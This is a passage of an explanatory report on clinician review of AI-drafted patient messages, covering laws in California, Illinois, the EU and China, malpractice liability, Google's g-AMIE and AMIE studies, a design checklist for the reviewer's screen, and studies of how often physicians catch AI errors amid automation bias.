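AB 3030 does not require clinician review. A clinic can comply by sending an unreviewed AI message with the notice and contact instructions. A newer California law, AB 1979, restricts this for clinical advice. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026), published before the signing, gave the same effective date.

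The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) bars clinics from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed human may practice medicine in California, which includes diagnosis and treatment. A clinic whose AI sent a patient a diagnosis under a prominent notice could therefore comply with AB 3030 and still violate AB 1979. AB 1979 does not cover automated communication that involves no professional judgment, such as reminders and notices that a record has changed.

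AB 1979 also requires clinics to take reasonable steps so that a provider whose care draws on AI output "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The much stricter April draft would have required clinics to ensure that a professional actually exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on AI output, and that no clinical decision rested solely on that output. The five-second approval would clearly have broken those rules, and each violation could have cost up to $2,500.

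The California Hospital Association objected to an earlier version because the hospital would be legally responsible for something only the individual practitioner could do or fail to do. The opponents listed by the Medical Board of California in May also included the records company Epic. The hospitals' objection was reasonable, because a hospital can't make a doctor think. But a hospital does decide how many drafts each doctor receives and how much time the doctor has for them, and legislators could have made hospitals answerable for those decisions.

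The clinic in the five-second case probably complied with the law as enacted, because the clinician kept the ability to judge the draft, even though they didn't use it. That might change if the clinic had assigned so many drafts that the clinician had only five seconds for each. A patient's lawyer or the board could then argue that the clinician lacked the ability to exercise judgment in practice.

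### Mandatory review in Illinois therapy

Illinois requires a professional's review outright, but only in mental health care. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, licensed professionals providing therapy or psychotherapy must review and approve any therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans that AI generates for them. They also may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, detect clients' emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with clients directly. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

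The ban on direct communication rules out live supervision of a therapy chatbot, because the chatbot would still be talking with the client. For a treatment plan, the remaining options are review before the client sees it, or a tool whose output only the therapist sees.

The Act defines a client's consent in some detail, and agreement to broad terms of use doesn't count. It has no comparable definition of review. The Act requires therapists to review AI-written treatment plans as well as approve them, which is a good argument that clicking to approve one after five seconds isn't enough. The state's licensing department or a court would have to decide what else the therapist should have done.

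### Human oversight in the EU

The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

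Medical software is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body. EU device rules require such assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and have no equivalent of the US exemption for software that advises professionals. How software is classified still depends largely on the purpose its maker declares. A drafting tool that really is administrative, as Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues considered theirs to be, would fall outside these duties.

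The oversight duty does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to start on August 2, 2027, but the EU institutions agreed in 2026 to postpone it to August 2, 2028. The agreed date is December 2, 2027 for systems that triage emergency patients, which the Act lists separately.

Even then, the Act will not set a minimum reading time or a required rate of catching errors. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, where at least two competent people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. For medical software, one careless five-second approval wouldn't necessarily put the hospital in breach, but a hospital where such approvals were normal would struggle to show that it had given its reviewers proper support.

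The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Under regulators' guidance, token human involvement doesn't take a decision out of that category, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. It is less clear whether advice in a portal message counts as such a decision, though a refusal of treatment would be more likely to count than a suggestion to rest an elbow.

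### China's limits on diagnosis and prescribing

China's 2022 trial rules for online medical care prohibit AI from impersonating a doctor or providing care in a doctor's place. The doctor who sees the patient must personally issue any prescription, and the rules forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Utah, by contrast, has granted waivers for pilot programs in which AI prescribes.

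China's rules treat advice and prescriptions differently. A doctor can use AI to help prepare advice, as long as the doctor is really the one providing the care. If the doctor approves the advice in five seconds, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the AI had taken the doctor's place, though the rules contain no test for adequate review. More careful review might not make an automatically generated prescription legal, because the rules ban generating prescriptions this way.

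Hospitals must also keep the text, audio and video records of online consultations for at least three years. An inspector could use them to see what a patient asked and what the doctor sent, but the records may not show how long the doctor spent on the reply.

### Who is liable when an approved draft is wrong

A clinician who approves an AI-generated draft takes responsibility for it as medical care. California physicians who use AI owe patients the same standard of care as other physicians, which the Medical Board of California describes as the skill and care of reasonably careful physicians in similar circumstances. State law doesn't require a live conversation before diagnosis or treatment if a careful physician could do without one.

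A malpractice case would depend on whether a reasonably careful physician would have sent that reply to that patient. Approving a draft in five seconds is not malpractice in itself. If the draft correctly explained how to request a refill, the patient has no injury to sue over. If it told someone with new chest pain to wait a week, and a careful physician would have noticed the danger, the physician faces a serious risk of liability, and the quick approval makes the physician's position worse. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence, so the patient could probably sue the clinic too.

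A clinician's approval creates less legal risk for the software's maker than for the clinician. California already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the bill summary at CalMatters. A vendor can still argue that the clinician should have caught the error and that this failure was a superseding cause, a later event that ends the responsibility of whoever made the earlier mistake.

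A second California bill, AB 2575, would have removed this defense. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), a defendant who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system could not have avoided liability by arguing that a professional failed to override it. The bill would have applied to hospitals as well as vendors. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* shows that the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026, the same day he signed AB 1979.

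A vendor can argue that it isn't liable because a clinician could have rejected the AI's advice, but that defense may fail. A later mistake by someone else generally relieves the vendor of responsibility only if the mistake was not reasonably foreseeable. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, is well known, and the FDA's guidance warns of it. A vendor that built a one-click approval button would therefore have difficulty persuading a court that it could not have foreseen a clinician approving advice too hastily.

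Patients in the EU will soon have a clearer way to claim compensation from the software's maker. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. If a software defect contributed to an injury, the maker owes the patient the same amount even if a clinician also made a mistake, although national law may let the maker recover part of the money from the clinic. The patient still has to show that the software was defective, and one bad draft may not be enough. In China, the Civil Code makes the medical institution pay when it or its staff were at fault, so a patient harmed by a carelessly approved draft would claim against the hospital.

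Hospitals and vendors can also divide the cost by contract. A hospital that agrees to review every draft before release may also be agreeing to bear the losses from errors its clinicians miss. Before signing, it should check whether its clinicians will have enough time to do the review.

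## How a review step is built

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer can't do much if the screen doesn't show what the AI based its advice on, or if the only choice is whether to send the message. In 2025 Google published a detailed design for g-AMIE, which interviews patients but leaves the advice to a physician. Google's researchers also ran a simulated trial and compared each case before and after the physician's edits.

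### An interview without advice

g-AMIE interviews the patient by text, and a physician reviews the case later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* calls this asynchronous oversight, because the patient and the physician don't have to be available at the same time. The gate covers only the advice, and no clinician reads the AI's questions before the patient does.

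The interview has three phases. In the first, g-AMIE asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the information it has collected and uses this to decide whether to keep asking. Once it has enough for a provisional list of diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it moves to the second phase and asks questions to help tell those diagnoses apart. It revises the list at every turn but doesn't show it to the patient.

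In the third phase, g-AMIE presents its summary to the patient, asks whether it is right, invites questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript. The summary lets the patient catch mistakes that a physician can't. If a patient mistyped the dose of a medicine, the transcript and the physician's note would match, so a reviewer comparing them would find nothing wrong.

Patients want to know what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may tell them. A second agent, the same underlying model with different instructions, therefore checks every reply for individualized medical advice before the patient sees it. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts to keep the chat moving. When one patient actor asked if the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and replied that it couldn't discuss specific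 possibilities at that point.

To test the screening agent, three medical students labeled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations between AMIE and patient actors. The students agreed only 80% of the time, so even people find it hard to tell advice from information. The researchers used the labels from the two students who agreed most as the reference, and the agent matched those labels on 96% of turns. The conversations averaged 13 turns, so if the agent's mistakes fell at random, about four conversations in ten would contain at least one. Some of those mistakes would be false alarms, and the interviewing agent has its own instructions to avoid giving advice, so the share of patients who receive advice should be much lower.

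The definition of advice could delay emergency care because it includes any referral or other intervention tailored to the patient. On a plain reading, that covers "Go to the emergency department now." A clinic that copied the design would need to exempt emergency advice from review. A simulated trial can't reveal this danger because patients played by actors don't get sicker while they wait.

### From the interview to the reviewer's screen

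When the interview ends, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard type of medical record named for its four sections: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the possible diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan (tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up).

The agent first writes the subjective and objective sections from the transcript, following a fixed template that requires "N/A" wherever information is missing. It then writes the assessment and plan from the transcript and the finished sections. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient that explains the possible diagnoses and next steps in plain language. The message has no fixed template, so it can sound more natural.

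This order is close to how physicians reason, but an early mistake can carry through to the end. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer who read only the draft message could not have noticed the mistake.

Google worked with ten outpatient physicians to design the screen, which it calls the clinician cockpit. In one-hour sessions, the physicians explained how they take over a patient's care from a colleague and then sketched the screen they would want. All ten preferred SOAP notes and wanted access to the full conversation. They also wanted to edit the AI's notes directly.

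The finished screen has the main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the draft but not the transcript. Below the draft, the physician can choose to release the message or, if the case doesn't contain enough information, request a follow-up consultation.

After the trial, the researchers interviewed seven physicians who had used the screen. The physicians wanted more than its two choices, including options to call the patient, schedule blood tests or scans, and send someone to emergency care, even by ambulance. They also wanted the screen to state whether the patient was in primary care or an emergency department, and to show the patient's history in bullet points instead of one long paragraph. They found editing mentally demanding, partly because they had to write the same case for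 the patient, other clinicians and the billing office.

### Sixty simulated consultations

The trial used 60 scenarios in the style of a clinical skills exam, with trained actors playing the patients. Each scenario ran once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision). The human interviewers also worked by text, had to withhold advice, and wrote a SOAP note and a patient message.

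Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases in the cockpit. They didn't know who had done each interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Finally, 19 other physicians rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
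|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualized medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages accepted by the reviewer, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Cases in which edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

g-AMIE withheld advice about as reliably as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with a difference of one scenario out of 60. Its lapses were also mild. Raters found no g-AMIE reply that definitely contained advice, compared with 5% of scenarios for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% for the physicians. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. One of the physicians, by contrast, ended a consultation about an epilepsy drug in pregnancy by announcing blood work and stressing that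 the dose needed adjusting. A single evaluator judged each conversation, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind g-AMIE, also scored the diagnoses against each scenario's known answer. This would be a serious weakness if it were the only evidence, but the physicians who rated the diagnoses also put g-AMIE ahead. g-AMIE asked 64.2% of the "red flag" questions prepared for each scenario, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% in the control groups. A good clinician wouldn't ask every one, but the reviewer may need an answer that g-AMIE never sought. Such gaps are easy to miss because a transcript shows only the questions that were asked.

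Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation did in an earlier AMIE study. The saving over an ordinary visit could be quite different, because typing a whole consultation is slow. g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than cases handled by humans, probably because its notes were wordier.

### What the reviewers' edits did

The reviewers released 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages and asked for a follow-up in the other four cases. Across the three groups, they saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections, most often the plan. They added tests, recommended more urgent care and corrected invented details, which were about as common in the human notes as in g-AMIE's. They also shortened g-AMIE's notes.

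Independent raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved diagnostic quality in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases, left it unchanged in 43 and reduced it in 13. Review improved more of the human interviewers' cases, with 12 for the early-career physicians and ten for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In g-AMIE's management plans, the edits tended to weaken the choice of tests but improve the follow-up. The raters also thought the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

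Some of this may come from the study's setup. Reviewers often cut g-AMIE's reasons for its diagnoses to make the note shorter, and a rater might count that as a loss. The reviewers also had no training in the task and didn't know which tests their imaginary clinic could offer. And an edit can harm a good draft more than it can improve it.

The result probably reflects more than a difference of opinion between doctors, because the raters knew the scenario's correct diagnosis and the reviewers didn't. A reviewer may therefore do more good by checking whether the advice is urgent enough and whether the facts match the transcript than by reordering a list of diagnoses.

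The comparison with the human interviewers needs more caution. The researchers write that the study likely underestimates clinicians' abilities, because the control groups had no training in this workflow. Medical schools often teach students to form a diagnosis while taking the history, so holding back a diagnosis was especially unnatural for the physicians. The scenarios were also constructed, and many were deliberately difficult. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

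Gemini 2.0 Flash is long out of date. A current model would probably write better drafts, leaving reviewers even less to improve.

### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

The Boston study by Brodeur and colleagues, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, used live supervision instead. AMIE showed 100 real patients tentative diagnoses that g-AMIE's design would have held for a physician. The Lancet published the study in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

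Seven internal medicine physicians supervised the chats after training on the four criteria for stopping one. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment and checked all the data, including the transcripts, to see whether the supervision was working.

The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but according to the preprint, they spoke up three times, either during a chat or at the end. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. By either count, being able to talk to the patient was more useful than being able to stop the chat.

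AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments (90%). It was among the first three for 73 patients (75%) and at the top for 55 (56%). The other 43 patients saw a list whose first diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although AMIE presented it only as a possibility to discuss. A supervisor can't be expected to catch most of these errors, because the right answer may depend on an examination or test that hasn't happened yet.

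These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. Three internists established each final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's output. But in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the internists relied on the judgment of the treating clinicians, many of whom had read AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced a clinician's diagnosis, AMIE may have been scored as correct because the clinician had adopted its suggestion. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these 52 cases than in those confirmed by a test, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

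The researchers withheld AMIE's management plans from patients and clinicians. Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE's plans and the clinicians' own plans similarly for safety and appropriateness, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the chart, which gave them an advantage. Withholding AMIE's plans was still sensible, because a patient who arrives expecting an impractical test may be hard to talk out of it.

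The study also shows how parts of a safety system can fail in practice. Two patients passed the screening because the reason recorded for their appointment wasn't what they really wanted to discuss. During the chat, they raised concerns that the study excluded, one about pregnancy and one about mental health, so they aren't counted among the 100. The treating clinicians were supposed to read the transcript before the visit, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to. Supervision required patients to share a computer screen, which ruled out anyone who had only a phone.

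Other companies have tried less intensive supervision. A general practitioner is assigned to every conversation with Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan Health. The doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. The doctor doesn't have to watch continuously, but someone still has to be available whenever patients are chatting.

### Why zero stops can't show that supervision worked

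Every patient in the Boston study had a supervisor, so there is no unsupervised group to compare them with. Nobody stopped a chat, so the power to do so can't have directly prevented any harm. The supervisors may have helped through their remarks and the conversations afterward, or they may have made no difference to the patients' health. The treating clinicians provided another check, and their contribution is just as hard to isolate.

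Patients knew that a physician was following the chat, which may also have changed how they behaved. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that it discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a model's answers less safe, so the chatbot might do worse when patients use it alone, even if no supervisor ever needed to intervene.

The 100 chats also came from two versions of the system. The researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after the first 50 chats because responses were slow. Fifty chats without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of about 6%, so the evidence for each version is weaker than the combined figure suggests.

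To find out what supervision adds, researchers would have to randomize patients to supervised or unsupervised chats. If unsupervised chats harmed one patient in 100 and supervision halved that rate, a trial would need roughly 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could compare how many errors remain uncorrected by the time of the appointment, because uncorrected errors are much more common than serious harm, though less important to patients.

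Google is running a larger study with Included Health, the virtual care company that sorts its own assistant's messages by risk. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced the study in February, before it had ethics approval. Google had launched it by June, and results don't appear to be out yet. The study will compare AI in virtual care with standard clinical practice among patients from across the United States. It should give much better evidence about whether such a service is safe and useful, but it won't isolate the effect of clinician review unless it also compares different levels of oversight.

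### An editor that gives the AI less to decide

Both of Google's systems let the AI work out a diagnosis. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor meant to limit the AI to organizing data. It produces reports on how well people with conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure are keeping to their treatment. The AI gathers medication lists, refills, readings from home devices and a short dialogue with the patient. For each topic, it drafts what happened, why it matters and what to do next. If data are missing, it notes this in the draft instead of guessing.

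The physician reviews the report on a single page, with charts beside the sentences they support. A claim that blood pressure has been rising, for example, would appear next to the readings so the physician can check it quickly. The physician can edit any sentence in place, tick a box to confirm the medications, choose when to follow up, and approve the report, but the AI can't approve or send anything.

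The software also labels each case urgent, needing attention or stable. If a patient has missed a critical monitoring task, such as daily blood pressure checks, the software labels the case urgent regardless of the other data. It is better to err toward urgent, because a patient could get worse unnoticed when readings are missing. But many people forget to take readings, and physicians may start to ignore the urgent label if most patients given it are fine.

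In practice, the AI does more than organize data, because "what to do next" is a recommendation. Three physicians scored 24 reports on 12 qualities, with 5 out of 10 meaning as good as their usual handwritten practice. The recommendations scored lowest, at 4.42, and the descriptions of how well patients had followed their treatment scored highest, at 5.25. The study and the gap are both small, but the result supports the original idea of having the AI describe the data and leaving the recommendation to the physician.

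The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and raised one minor safety concern. They did not feel that the reports saved them time, and rated them 4.79 on average for time savings. Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox, in which physicians who remain responsible for a report have to check all of it, however good the draft is. That explanation is plausible, but the study relied on the physicians' impressions and did not time them with and without the AI. The low rate of editing could also mean either that the drafts were good or that the physicians missed errors.

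### A checklist for the reviewer's screen

No study has tested the full list below. Physicians in these studies asked for some of the items, and others are inferences from what went wrong.

Before deciding, the reviewer must be able to see:

- the patient's own words, in full, next to the draft. A summary can leave out the symptom that matters.
- the relevant parts of the chart, including current medicines, allergies, recent results and upcoming appointments. Neither of Google's systems had access to the chart.
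- the evidence for each recommendation, placed beside it. This could be a chart entry, a home reading or a guideline, and it also helps with the FDA's condition that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation.
- what is missing, such as an overdue test or a warning sign that the AI never asked about.
- the exact message the patient will receive, separate from the clinical note.
- everything the AI has already told the patient, including any automatic safety message.
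- how urgent the case looks, how long the patient has been waiting, and where the patient is receiving care.

The screen doesn't need to show the model's stated confidence or its full reasoning. In Boston, AMIE's confidence rose as the chats went on but didn't indicate whether its diagnosis was right. Brodeur and colleagues doubt that reading AMIE's reasoning would make physicians more accurate, and they withheld the reasoning from the treating clinicians partly because it was too long to read before a visit.

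From the same screen, the reviewer must be able to:

- release the message unchanged, or edit any part of it first.
- discard the draft and write a new reply from scratch.
- ask the patient a question and hold the advice until the answer arrives.
- phone the patient, book a visit, order a test or arrange emergency care.
- release urgent safety advice at once while holding the rest.
- correct a fact or diagnosis in the note and see whether the patient message still matches it.
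- pass the case to a colleague with the right expertise, or to whoever is on duty next.

If nobody acts on a draft, the software should alert another clinician as the wait grows. It must never release the draft when a timer runs out, because the patient would then see a draft that no clinician had approved.

The software should also keep the AI's original draft, the final message, the reviewer's decision and how long the review took. Google's researchers could tell that edits had made some diagnoses worse only because they had saved both versions. A clinic that overwrites the draft loses the evidence it needs to judge its reviewers.

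## How many errors reviewers catch

A clinic that saves the original AI drafts can see which errors its reviewers corrected, but not which ones they missed. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing in advance which drafts contain errors. Biro and colleagues had this information in their simulation of portal messaging, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025.

### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

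The participants were 20 practicing primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each reviewed AI drafts answering 18 patient messages and could edit them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
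- generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with clear signs of diabetic ketoacidosis

A reviewer could check the first two against a drug list and the current vaccine guidance. The other two were dangerous mainly because of what they left out. For example, advice about a stomach virus can be sound and still be the wrong reply to that child's family.

For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Only five flagged the ketoacidosis draft, and only one corrected all four faulty drafts. Still, 75% of the physicians called the drafts safe to use and 90% called them trustworthy, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

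Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Because 13 to 15 missed the error in each draft, another four to eight must have edited the message but left the error in. A clinic therefore can't assume that a physician who edited a message also checked it for errors.

### From misses to a catch rate

Of the 20 physicians, five to seven (25% to 35%) caught the error in each faulty draft. On average, the physicians caught about one third of the faulty drafts.

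The chest symptom example earlier uses this catch rate. At a catch rate of 25%, the benefit left to weigh against the clinician's time falls from 0.94 units of harm to about 0.35. Below about 20%, review does more harm than good even before counting the clinician's time, so the uncertainty in the estimate matters when deciding whether to use review.

If five of 20 physicians catch an error, that result is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 9% to 49%. For seven of 20, the range is 15% to 59%. Testing more physicians would narrow those ranges, but the study would still include only four errors. If the researchers had used a tenfold overdose instead of a misspelled name, the physicians might have done much better.

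The simulation may understate how well reviewers catch errors. No real patient was waiting for a reply, and a doctor who has known a child for years may notice things that a doctor reading about an invented child would miss. Some physicians may also have seen the typo and considered it harmless.

But the catch rate may be lower in practice. The physicians knew that researchers would examine their work, and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. In the cancer simulation, by comparison, a risk of severe harm was reported in only 7% of judgments. A clinician working through an inbox after a day of appointments encounters fewer errors and is more tired. A busy clinic should probably assume a rate below one third until its own tests provide a better estimate.

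Clinicians do better at some other checking tasks. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewing AI-written medical summaries without assistance found 50.4% of the omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 12 radiologists caught 61.8% of missing words on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. A missing word is easier to notice than a missing diagnosis, but the spread among the radiologists is still a good reason not to apply one clinic-wide catch rate to every reviewer.

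### Trials with wrong advice

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians answering without AI drafts, so it is unclear how many of their physicians would have recognized the child's ketoacidosis on their own. Randomized trials can help separate the AI's influence from mistakes physicians would make without it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

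Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases when they were offered error-free advice and 76.1% when they were offered flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in each case where it appeared. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. But the comparison group had correct AI advice, which probably improved its scores, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice.

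Other researchers have studied errors that the AI made by itself. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI suggested diagnoses during every consultation, but physicians saw them in only some. When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, physicians submitted the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

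The difference could be due to chance, and one of the three authors works for the software's maker. The 38.8% figure is still useful because it shows how often a doctor and an AI can make the same mistake independently. A clinic that counts every shared error as automation bias will overestimate how common that bias is.

In the clearest counterexample, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They also gave them advice from a model that performed poorly on such cases. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. Without AI, physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions,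 which was not statistically significantly different from 56.3%.

The physicians often used a bad recommendation as a starting point and made a better plan by adjusting the amount of fluid or of drugs that raise blood pressure. But with AI, they chose the exact treatment it recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI, and they were not significantly less likely to do so when the recommendation was poor. Specialists choosing from a grid of treatments may find it easier to adjust a recommendation than family doctors who see a finished, polite message that only needs a click.

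### Why errors get past reviewers

Reviewers probably miss errors partly because errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In an earlier mammography experiment, recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust by first showing 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

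A clinician who reviews portal drafts sees far more than ten good examples. At 20 drafts a day, of which 1% are harmful, they will see about one harmful draft in a working week. Better models will make harmful drafts rarer, which is good for patients overall, but reviewers may then catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

Fluent writing may hide errors, though the evidence is less direct. At NYU Langone Health, residents edited AI-written summaries of hospital stays less than physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. This is consistent with polished text discouraging checking, but the AI's summaries might also have contained more errors to begin with. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the effect of fluency as plausible but found no study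 that tested it directly.

Fox and colleagues note that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements. Omissions should be especially hard to catch, however. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI-written legal documents, argues that a reader can find an omission only by redoing the work. One possible reason for the physicians' result is that the patient's message contained the warning signs, so a physician who read it carefully could notice them. With only four faulty drafts, the study may also have been too small to detect a real difference between the two kinds of error.

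Reviewers are less protected against an omission when the missing fact is in the chart, particularly if they read an AI summary of the chart instead of the original notes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians who tried such summaries complained more often about missing information than about invented information. One summary described a patient's moderate heart valve narrowing as severe. If a draft repeated that error, a reviewer who checked it against the summary could approve it because the two texts agreed.

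Time pressure probably makes all of this worse, but these trials did not test this by giving some physicians less time than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, lends the idea some support by reporting that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. If checking a dose means opening three other screens, a hurried clinician may skip the check.

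A draft can also influence reviewers before they form their own opinion. After reading "this sounds like a stomach virus", a physician may look for signs of a virus in the message instead of asking what is wrong with the child. Chen and colleagues suspected that this had happened to the oncologists in their study.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### Writing one's own assessment first

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's draft only partly protects reviewers from its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI wrong, the physician gave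 up the correct answer.

Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the physician may not matter much. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes, physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources in either order.

A full assessment before every draft would also use up much of the time that drafting is meant to save. A quicker option is for the reviewer to read the patient's message and choose a level of urgency before seeing the draft. If the draft recommends slower care than the reviewer chose, the software can hold it and flag the disagreement. None of these studies tested this, but it targets the most dangerous kind of error and adds only a few seconds to reading the message.

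#### Links to the record

After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI-written summaries to the original clinical note, which should make false statements quicker to check. The links don't help reviewers notice facts the AI left out, because an omitted fact has no link.

Links can also make a wrong answer more convincing. When the physicians in Chanda's study were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI's answer. If they thought at least one did, they kept their answer in 8 of 23. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the advice is correct.

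The numbers are small. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have given higher ratings. A clinic should still show reviewers the exact sentence or result that a recommendation depends on, because a link to a long guideline on the same topic may reassure them without helping them check the recommendation.

#### Explanations and lists of options

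In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, those who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, about as often as radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

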